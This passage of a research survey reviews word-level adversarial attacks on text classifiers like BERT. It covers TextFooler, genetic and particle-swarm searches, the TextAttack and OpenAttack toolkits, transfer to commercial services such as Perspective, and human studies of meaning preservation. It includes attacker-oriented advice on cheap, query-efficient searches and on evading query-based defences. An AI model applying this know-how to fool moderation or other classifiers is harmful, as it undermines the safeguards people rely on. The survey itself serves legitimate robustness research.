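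The genetic attack's figures are harder to compare. For the LSTM result, Alzantot and colleagues shortened the reviews and capped changes at 20% of the words. When TextFooler attacked BERT on AG's News, it changed 22% of the words on average, so many of its successes would have failed under a 20% cap. TextFooler also accepted less similar substitutes than the genetic attack did. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often.

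Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the published results of earlier attacks, and described this as an indirect comparison on the same model architecture. For SNLI, they compared TextFooler's 95.8% success rate with the genetic attack's 70% and named InferSent as the victim model for both, but Alzantot and colleagues had run the genetic attack on a simpler network that adds up word embeddings. The IMDB comparison also includes TextBugger's white-box result.

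The genetic attack's result against BERT on IMDB comes from only 50 reviews, so chance alone could move the success rate by about 14 points either way. The conversion may also be slightly wrong for this row, because an after-attack accuracy of 45.7% is impossible with 50 reviews. With 22 correct answers it would be 44%, and with 23 it would be 46%. But 21 out of 46 is 45.7%, and the fake-news result of 58.3%, also reported for 50 texts, is 28 out of 48. Li and colleagues may therefore have counted only the texts that BERT classified correctly before the attack, which would make the success rate on IMDB 54% instead of 50%. Either figure is far below TextFooler's 85%.

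In a smaller discrepancy, Jin and colleagues give BERT's accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews as 97.0% in a table and 95.6% in the text. The table in an earlier version of their paper lists 95.6%, with 743 queries per review instead of 827. The 95.6% in the text is probably left over from the older experiment. Li and colleagues use most of the older figures in their comparison. TextFooler's success rate is about 93% with either accuracy figure.

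Much larger differences appeared when other researchers ran the same attacks against their own BERT classifiers. Zang and colleagues tested the genetic attack, and the CLARE team tested the other two. Both groups used texts of at most 100 words.

| Attack on BERT | Dataset | Success rate in the main table | Success rate in the other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | IMDB | 49.7% | 87.5% |
| Genetic | SNLI | 83.6% | 44.3% |
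| TextFooler | Yelp | 93.1% | 77.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Yelp | 94.7% | 71.8% |
| TextFooler | AG's News | 86.7% | 56.1% |
| BERT-Attack | AG's News | 88.7% | 63.4% |

In one test the genetic attack did much better on IMDB than on SNLI, and in the other it did much worse. TextFooler and BERT-Attack also reversed rank on Yelp. These differences are far larger than the two-point gap between TextFooler and BERT-Attack on most rows of the main table, so that gap is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Rates for one attack can differ even within a single paper. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR reviews in one experiment and 91.1% in another, both against BERT.

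### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't query the target model might build adversarial examples against a different model and hope that they transfer. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving examples that had fooled one model to other models. Li and colleagues did the same for BERT-Attack. The table compares each receiving model's accuracy on these examples with its usual accuracy.

| Attack | Dataset | Made for | Tested on | Usual accuracy | Accuracy on the examples |
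|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB | CNN | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | LSTM | CNN | 89.2% | 74.9% |
| TextFooler | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% |
| TextFooler | SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 83% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 78% |
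| BERT-Attack | IMDB | BERT-large | BERT | 90.9% | 71% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | ESIM | BERT | 85.1% | 60% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | BERT | ESIM | 76.2% | 59% |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI | BERT-large | BERT | 85.1% | 45% |

The film reviews altered by TextFooler hardly transferred to BERT. Those made for the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by only three points, and those made for the CNN by less than one. The true effect is probably a little larger, because the test used only reviews that another model had originally classified correctly, and such reviews tend to be easier. Jin and colleagues concluded that examples made for more accurate models generally transfer better. Their IMDB results don't fit this well, since examples made for the LSTM lowered the CNN's accuracy more than examples made for BERT did.

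Entailment examples transferred much better, with drops of 17 to 40 points. This may be partly because some swaps changed the correct answer, as the human studies of both attacks suggest. A good model would then change its answer, and the test would count that as a successful transfer. Similar models also share more weaknesses. Examples made for BERT-large damaged BERT-base more than examples made for an LSTM or ESIM did.

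In TextBugger, a different Li and colleagues altered texts to fool their own models, then sent them to commercial services. On IMDB, between 14.5% and 31.4% of these texts fooled the services. These rates may overstate how well the attacks transferred, because Amazon's service misclassified 24.7% of unaltered reviews and 25.1% of those altered to fool the LSTM. Li and colleagues don't say whether they excluded reviews that the services already got wrong.

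The evidence from Google's Perspective is stronger, because Perspective correctly labeled 98.7% of the unaltered comments. It misclassified 60% of comments when TextBugger attacked it directly, and 23% to 38% of comments altered to attack other models, depending on the model. Even a success rate of one in four might be enough for an attacker posting thousands of comments.

DeepWordBug's examples transferred far better than any of these. Gao and colleagues tested them across four word-level LSTMs, which differed in whether they processed text in one direction or both and in how their embeddings were initialized. The receiving models' accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The four models were similar, and the attack could misspell up to 30 words per text. Misspellings may also transfer more easily than synonyms between word-level models, because a misspelled word is outside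 every such model's vocabulary, whereas a synonym helps the attacker only if the receiving model treats it differently from the original word.

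## TextAttack and the benchmarking of search methods, 2020

Until 2020, each attack had its own code. To compare a new attack with an old one, researchers had to either quote the old one's published figures or rebuild it from its paper, which might omit details that affected the result. Papers also tended to change several things at once. If a paper introduced both a new search method and new constraints on word swaps, a higher success rate could come from a better search or from looser constraints. Yoo and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2019, in which a paper ranked its attack above the genetic attack although the new attack had no constraint to preserve the text's meaning. They also could not reproduce the paper's results.

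### Attacks as recipes

Morris and colleagues released TextAttack in May 2020 so that researchers could change one part of an attack at a time. It builds every attack from four parts:

- The transformation proposes changes to a text, such as swapping a word for a neighbour in the embeddings.
- The constraints reject changes that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity.
- The goal function queries the victim, decides whether the attack has succeeded and, if not, scores how close it came.
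- The search method uses those scores to decide which text to change next.

A full set of choices is called a recipe. These are TextAttack's recipes for TextFooler and the genetic attack:

| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Swap a word for one of its 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours |
| Constraints | Word similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech; minimum sentence similarity | Word similarity of at least 0.75; at most 20% of words changed; a language model keeps the best 4 candidates |
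| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Search method | Rank the words by deletion, then replace them in that order | Genetic algorithm with 60 texts and up to 20 generations |

The genetic recipe's word constraint is a maximum squared distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so this matches the similarity of 0.75 in the table. Both recipes leave stop words unchanged and, unlike the original genetic attack, change each word at most once.

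### The same constraints for both searches

A researcher can test whether TextFooler's search is better than the genetic algorithm by swapping only the last row of the table. Morris and colleagues did this in their study of how well altered texts keep their meaning. They attacked BERT on 1,000 MR reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with stricter ones they chose using human ratings.

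| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of constraints, although the gap of 1.4 points under the stricter set could be due to chance. Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser constraints. Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most four points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by about 80. The genetic search needed 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's search under TextFooler's constraints and more than 160 times as many under the stricter ones.

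### Differences between papers and code

TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler sets the minimum word similarity to 0.5, as in the released code, rather than 0.7, as in the paper. The difference probably matters a great deal, because the stricter version of TextFooler requires a word similarity of 0.9, and removing only that constraint raised its success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%.

Some of TextAttack's recipes also differ from the original attacks. The TextBugger recipe ranks all the words in a text without first looking for the most important sentences. The particle swarm recipe does not limit the share of words changed, whereas Zang and colleagues allowed 25%. The 2020 recipe for BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936, although BAE's paper gives 0.8. TextAttack's correction for the missing π in TextFooler's code turns 0.8 into 0.936 (1 − 0.2/π), but the result is an angular similarity,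 and the BAE recipe uses it as a cosine similarity.

Morris and colleagues compared the success rates reported in the original papers with those they got by running TextAttack's recipes on its own victim models. The table shows some of the larger differences and one close match.

| Attack | Victim | Dataset | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
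| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT | AG's News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| Particle swarm | BERT | SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| BAE | BERT | MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| BAE | LSTM | IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| Genetic | LSTM | IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |

TextAttack's developers explain some of these gaps. For the genetic attack, they ran Jia and colleagues' faster version, which has stricter language constraints. For the particle swarm, they merged the synonym lists that Zang and colleagues had built for three datasets, which gave the attack more substitutes. They expected BAE to do better against their LSTM because their LSTM used ordinary GloVe embeddings, while BAE's developers had used counter-fitted ones. But BAE takes its substitutes from a language model, and its success rate also rose against BERT, so the embeddings can't be the whole explanation. The IMDB figures come from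 only 100 reviews because some attacks would have needed more than four days for 1,000.

### OpenAttack

TextAttack's fixed structure suits attacks that change one word or letter at a time, but not attacks that rewrite a whole sentence. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second toolkit that lets each attack follow its own procedure and supplies shared tools for finding synonyms, accessing the victim model and measuring the results. It started with 15 attacks, six of which TextAttack lacked. Three of those six rewrite or generate whole sentences.

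OpenAttack also supported Chinese and could attack several texts in parallel. Using two processes reduced the time for a particle swarm attack from 102 to 52 seconds per text. These advantages have since shrunk. In a later paper on TextAttack's design, Morris and colleagues describe a parallel mode for computers with several graphics processors, and TextAttack now has recipes for Chinese, French and Spanish.

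Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks against BERT on 1,000 sentences from SST, with a limit of 500 queries per sentence. Nine of the results are:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 131 | 5.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 52 | 2.4 |
| Particle swarm | 82% | 178 | 102.4 |
| PWWS | 78% | 125 | 5.3 |
| BAE | 77% | 103 | 3.0 |
| HotFlip | 47% | 105 | 2.8 |
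| DeepWordBug | 46% | 22 | 1.0 |
| Genetic | 36% | 242 | 54.1 |
| TextBugger | 25% | 150 | 8.5 |

This is a poor guide to which search is best, because each attack kept its own default constraints. The query limit also hurts the genetic attack, which needs roughly 300 queries per generation and so reaches the limit before finishing the second. Zang and colleagues had measured a 66% success rate for it against BERT on the same dataset. The figures for how much each attack changed the text are also hard to interpret. BAE changed 68% of the words and TextFooler 11%, yet BAE's texts were closer to the originals in edit distance, possibly because inserting a word shifts all the later ones and a word-by-word comparison would count them as changed.

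### Five ways to search

If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, usually far too many to test.

Greedy search with importance ranking, as in TextFooler, goes through the words once. Full greedy search, as in Kuleshov and colleagues' attack, retests every substitute for every word after each swap. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts at each step instead of one.

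Keeping more than one text can help, as an invented example shows. Three swaps are available, and the predicted label changes when the probability of the correct label falls below 0.50.

| Swaps made | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.78 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.62 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.52 |

Greedy search makes swap A first, then B, then C, and fails. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, so at the second step it tests B with C and succeeds.

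The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation keep a much larger set of texts, usually 60, and combine them over several rounds. In each round, the genetic algorithm tries substitutes for one randomly chosen word in each text, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the text. Yoo and colleagues' version of the particle swarm tries substitutes for every word in each text. The table shows how the number of queries grows, where p is the number of texts in the set and g is the number of rounds. The last two columns apply the formulas with T = 10, b = 8, p = 60 and g = 20.

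| Search method | Growth in queries | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with importance ranking | W × T | 200 | 1,500 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 4,000 | 225,000 |
| Beam | b × W² × T | 32,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

These are rough upper limits, and most searches stop much earlier. Constraints also remove many of the substitutes before the attack queries the victim.

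Population-based searches often return to texts they have already tested, so TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs to avoid repeating queries. When Morris and colleagues attacked BERT on 100 SST sentences, the genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries, of which 736 were repeats. The particle swarm attack averaged 3,745, of which 3,080 were repeats. The query count for the genetic attack will therefore be about 3.5 times as high in a paper that includes repeats as in one that leaves them out.

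### The search benchmark

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to test these search methods with everything else held constant. They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 MR reviews and 1,000 SNLI pairs, and an LSTM on the Yelp and MR reviews. They ran every search in three search spaces:

| Source of substitutes | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity and BERTScore of at least 0.9, same part of speech |
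| HowNet | BERTScore of at least 0.9, same part of speech |
| WordNet | Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9, same part of speech |

BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by comparing BERT's representations of their words. No search could change a stop word or change any word twice.

For greedy search with importance ranking, they tried five ways to order the words: by the effect of deleting each word, by the effect of replacing it with the unknown token, by PWWS's score, by gradient, and at random. The next table gives success rates in percent with no limit on queries. Each cell lists the rates for embeddings, HowNet and WordNet, in that order.

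| Search method | BERT, Yelp | BERT, MR | BERT, SNLI | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked: random | 29.9 / 72.3 / 53.9 | 17.6 / 48.8 / 53.4 | 18.3 / 82.6 / 46.2 | 47.4 / 88.3 / 74.6 | 34.4 / 68.0 / 71.8 |
| Ranked: gradient | 33.2 / 77.6 / 53.7 | 19.8 / 56.6 / 53.4 | 18.8 / 68.4 / 46.9 | 49.3 / 90.0 / 75.3 | 35.4 / 76.6 / 72.8 |
| Ranked: unknown token | 33.2 / 92.3 / 55.3 | 17.8 / 53.6 / 55.6 | 19.3 / 85.1 / 47.3 | 49.3 / 95.2 / 75.8 | 35.8 / 81.0 / 72.0 |
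| Ranked: deletion | 33.7 / 91.9 / 54.3 | 17.0 / 53.6 / 54.0 | 18.5 / 84.8 / 46.7 | 49.1 / 95.2 / 75.3 | 36.2 / 80.2 / 72.0 |
| Ranked: PWWS | 35.3 / 95.1 / 58.2 | 21.0 / 73.6 / 58.2 | 19.8 / 86.9 / 49.1 | 51.2 / 97.3 / 77.8 | 37.6 / 86.2 / 73.4 |
| Full greedy | 39.5 / 93.2 / 63.2 | 20.6 / 78.6 / 59.4 | 19.8 / 87.3 / 49.6 | 53.0 / 98.2 / 80.0 | 38.4 / 87.6 / 74.2 |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0 / 95.0 / 65.9 | 21.4 / 80.6 / 64.6 | 20.1 / 89.2 / 52.0 | 53.2 / 98.5 / 81.7 | 38.6 / 88.6 / 75.6 |
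| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 / 95.6 / 67.3 | 21.8 / 81.2 / 65.8 | 20.1 / 89.4 / 52.6 | 53.5 / 98.6 / 82.3 | 38.6 / 88.8 / 76.0 |
| Genetic | 37.6 / 89.3 / 62.1 | 21.8 / 80.0 / 65.6 | 20.0 / 89.0 / 52.2 | 51.3 / 98.3 / 78.5 | 39.0 / 88.6 / 76.0 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 / 96.6 / 74.9 | 21.8 / 82.4 / 65.4 | 20.1 / 89.1 / 51.9 | 54.9 / 98.8 / 84.4 | 39.0 / 89.0 / 76.6 |

The search space usually made more difference than the search method. Against BERT on MR, every search method had a success rate between 17% and 22% when substitutes came from word embeddings, while switching to HowNet raised particle swarm's rate from 21.8% to 82.4%. The search method mattered most on MR with HowNet, where ranking words by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of reviews and full greedy search on 78.6%.

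Beam search and the particle swarm were the strongest methods overall. The particle swarm's average lead over beam search with a width of 8 was only 1.2 points, and most of that came from the long Yelp reviews. On SNLI it had no lead at all. It also needed far more queries, as these averages per successful attack on BERT show, again for embeddings, HowNet and WordNet:

| Search method | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
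|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked: deletion | 189 / 364 / 238 | 29 / 59 / 40 | 22 / 47 / 30 |
| Ranked: PWWS | 259 / 1,300 / 395 | 41 / 205 / 71 | 26 / 116 / 42 |
| Full greedy | 810 / 3,668 / 1,480 | 35 / 214 / 69 | 7 / 77 / 19 |
| Beam, width 8 | 5,546 / 19,810 / 9,674 | 175 / 632 / 303 | 18 / 125 / 49 |
| Genetic | 5,098 / 11,015 / 8,257 | 516 / 1,670 / 1,063 | 78 / 477 / 250 |
| Particle swarm | 20,279 / 62,346 / 28,971 | 2,413 / 2,039 / 2,078 | 1,248 / 398 / 975 |

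On SNLI with embeddings, full greedy search needed seven queries and ranking by deletion needed 22. The constraints there leave so few substitutes that testing them all takes fewer queries than ranking the words. An average premise and hypothesis together have about 22 words, so the search probably ranked the words of both.

Two of the more elaborate methods did poorly for the number of queries they used. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with a width of 8 in 11 of the 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS beat full greedy search in two tests and needed more queries in eight. Ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with the unknown token did at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 tests, so an attacker without access to the model's gradients loses little at this step.

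Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other two datasets. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches succeeded more often at low limits, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind. At the lowest limits, random order beat ranking by deletion because it uses no queries for ranking, but it fell behind at higher limits.

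Beam search also altered the texts least. In attacks on BERT using HowNet, it changed 2.4% of the words in Yelp reviews that every search method had successfully altered, compared with 5.1% for ranking by deletion and 6.1% for the particle swarm.

Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm optimization otherwise. For texts of a sentence or two, they prefer beam search, which is fast enough at that length. An attacker who pays for each query would probably choose greedy search with importance ranking for longer texts, since on Yelp it achieved 71% to 95% of particle swarm's success rate against BERT with about 1% of the queries.

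TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* also advises against comparing complete recipes directly. Running two recipes on the same victim model and texts removes some of the earlier problems, but each recipe still has its own constraints.

### Later search methods and later use

Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, tried to match the particle swarm's success rate with fewer queries. Ordinary beam search keeps only the best b texts, so a bad early choice affects all later steps. Their version keeps every text it already has and adds the best three new ones. The attack uses this version for short texts. For long texts, it tries ordinary beam search first and uses the new version only if that fails.

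They gave every attack the same synonyms, from HowNet and WordNet combined. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Attack | IMDB | SST | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 94.7% | 79.9% | 92.5% | 45.1% |
| Genetic | 99.8% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 64.7% |
| Particle swarm | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.9% | 78.4% |
| Improved beam search | 100% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 79.7% |

The improved beam search and the particle swarm have nearly the same success rates, but the beam search used only a quarter as many queries against BERT on IMDB. Zhao and colleagues point out that fewer queries also make an attack harder to stop, because some defences look for suspicious series of queries.

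TextAttack has grown from 16 attacks to 24, and a user can still run most of them with a single command. The additions include a 2023 variant of the particle swarm, an attack that inserts invisible characters, and CLARE. Researchers still use the older recipes as ready-made tests. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers, took its candidate attacks, including BERT-Attack, from TextAttack and OpenAttack. Both toolkits mainly support widely used languages, and *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes a separate system for building such tests in Tibetan.

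## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning: human studies from 2020 on

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label that a person would give. From 2020 on, researchers who had not designed the attacks tested such claims on larger groups of readers. Morris and colleagues began by separating four constraints that an altered text may have to meet:

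| Constraint | Original | Altered text that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics: the meaning stays the same | a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike |
| Grammaticality: no new errors | A grating, emaciated flick | A grates, lanky flick |
| Overlap: most characters stay the same | Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
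| Non-suspicion: the text looks unmodified | Great character interaction | Gargantuan character interaction |

They made up the overlap example, but the other three come from TextFooler's attacks on BERT.

An attacker may not need all four. Someone hiding a copied essay from a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while someone sharing an illegal PDF can leave obvious changes because the readers already know the file is altered. A change can also preserve a text's meaning but not its correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a text given to a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. A text can also keep its label after its meaning has changed, which explains much of the disagreement between the studies below.

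### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Earlier studies had often asked readers how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues warned that this question favours attacks that leave most words unchanged. They showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side with the changes highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4. Ten workers rated each text, with 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset.

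TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below 4. The two scores are only loosely comparable because TextFooler had attacked BERT and the genetic attack had attacked an LSTM. The workers also disagreed a lot, with typically only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer.

Morris and colleagues checked the grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. They found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as a plural word after "a" or "an". Across 3,115 texts, the number of these rose from 20 to 294.

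In a third test, workers saw single MR reviews and judged whether a computer had altered each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They caught 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but has stricter constraints. They chose the two similarity thresholds in stages:

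1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9.
2. With that fixed, they generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts for each. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

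TFAdjusted also rejected any swap that introduced an error according to LanguageTool. TextFooler's thresholds were 0.5 for words and 0.878 for sentences, but its sentence threshold isn't directly comparable with TFAdjusted's 0.98 because the two attacks use different sentence encoders.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without the word threshold |
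|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | – | 95.1% → 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even with the strict sentence threshold and the grammar checker in place. Removing only the grammar checker never raised the success rate by more than two points. Workers also found TFAdjusted's texts harder to spot than TextFooler's, correctly guessing whether a text had been altered 58.8% of the time.

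The grammar checker misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. They also found that counter-fitted embeddings tend to place a word closer to its other forms than to its synonyms, so a strict threshold on word similarity favours swaps such as a wrong verb ending, which the checker often misses.

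Even so, some of the surviving examples are convincing. One negative review said "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and changing "film" to "films" made BERT label it positive. Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one, by changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits". TextFooler's nine included changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. These two substitutions change the meaning, so a different label from BERT is reasonable.

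### Rating one swap at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate single word swaps, because readers comparing two long reviews may skim over the changes. For each of four attacks on BERT, workers rated 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 swaps shown in a short fragment of the text. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate whether the swap preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

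| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The wording of the question also affected the workers' answers. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "good" could replace "bad", until Hauser and colleagues added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the context.

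PWWS lost the most when workers saw the context, probably because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 of PWWS's swaps in news items and found that 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym for another sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which fits a different sense.

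Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole attacks were valid, meaning that every swap in the text was acceptable:

share of valid attacks = sum over i of (share of attacks with i swaps) × v^i

Here v is the share of single swaps that workers accepted. At TextFooler's 24%, an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. Over all successful attacks, the estimated share of valid ones was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

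The formula assumes that whether one swap is acceptable doesn't depend on the other swaps in the same text. Hauser and colleagues argued that this makes the estimated share of valid attacks too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But it could also make the estimate too low. If every text had three swaps and the acceptable ones all fell in the same texts, 24% of the attacks would be valid, not 1.4%. The low ratings for single swaps are therefore stronger evidence than the 96% to 99% estimate.

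### Whether readers still give the same label

Xu and colleagues asked workers whether altered Yelp reviews of up to 50 words were good paraphrases of the originals, how natural they read, and what sentiment they expressed. They compared TextFooler, HotFlip with whole-word swaps, and a method that swaps in nearest neighbours one at a time, using 50 texts per attack at each level of damage to the classifier. Only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. Workers rated its texts slightly more natural than the originals, though with 50 texts the difference may be chance. All three attacks sometimes fooled the classifier by reversing the review's sentiment, which Xu and colleagues called a way of cheating.

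How often the label changes depends on the task. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared TextFooler with their own attack, using 200 texts per dataset and three workers per text. On IMDB, the workers' majority label was correct for 88.0% of the originals and 84.0% of TextFooler's versions. On pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing, the share of correct labels fell from 85.0% to 71.5%. A single poor synonym, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer", can change whether two questions ask the same thing, whereas a film review usually has other clues to its label.

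The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 people to judge more than 3,000 original and altered texts from IMDB, Yelp and MR, each at most 50 words long. Nine attacks from TextAttack produced the altered texts to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, unpaired and without knowing which was which, then four more altered texts beside their originals.

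Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. They suspected a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, improved version | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy search | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
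| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic, faster version | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

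The four attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings were the only ones for which participants' labels did not differ significantly between the altered and original texts. A likely reason is that counter-fitting keeps antonyms out of the candidate lists better than a masked language model does. For BAE and CLARE, participants gave the original label barely more often than the 50% expected by chance.

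People classified 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, only three points below the figure for unaltered texts, which supports Jin and colleagues' claim that people still classify its reviews correctly. Their claim about meaning has less support, because TextFooler's score of 2.47 is about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" on the study's scale. That score may slightly understate how well the attack preserves meaning, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts evenly across different shares of changed words, up to 40%. More changes made the meaning less clear but had no measurable effect on the labels.

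One of their findings probably comes from a mistake in coding the answers. They report that participants were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors (73.0%) than with them (44.6%). The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting an error, participants were actually more suspicious of texts with errors, which is much less surprising. The same mistake would explain why CLARE scored highest for errors present in its texts but lowest for errors added to the originals.

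### People writing the attacks

People might keep a text's meaning better than algorithms do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers attack a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could only replace single words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Colours showed them which words mattered most to the model, and they saw its new confidence after each round of changes. Other workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews.

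| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept, successful attacks | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

Crowd workers fooled the model on about half the reviews, but often by changing the sentiment. Their successful texts were not significantly more natural than the algorithms'. When the same workers could ignore meaning and grammar, they succeeded 86% of the time, so the constraints make the task hard for people too. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowd workers.

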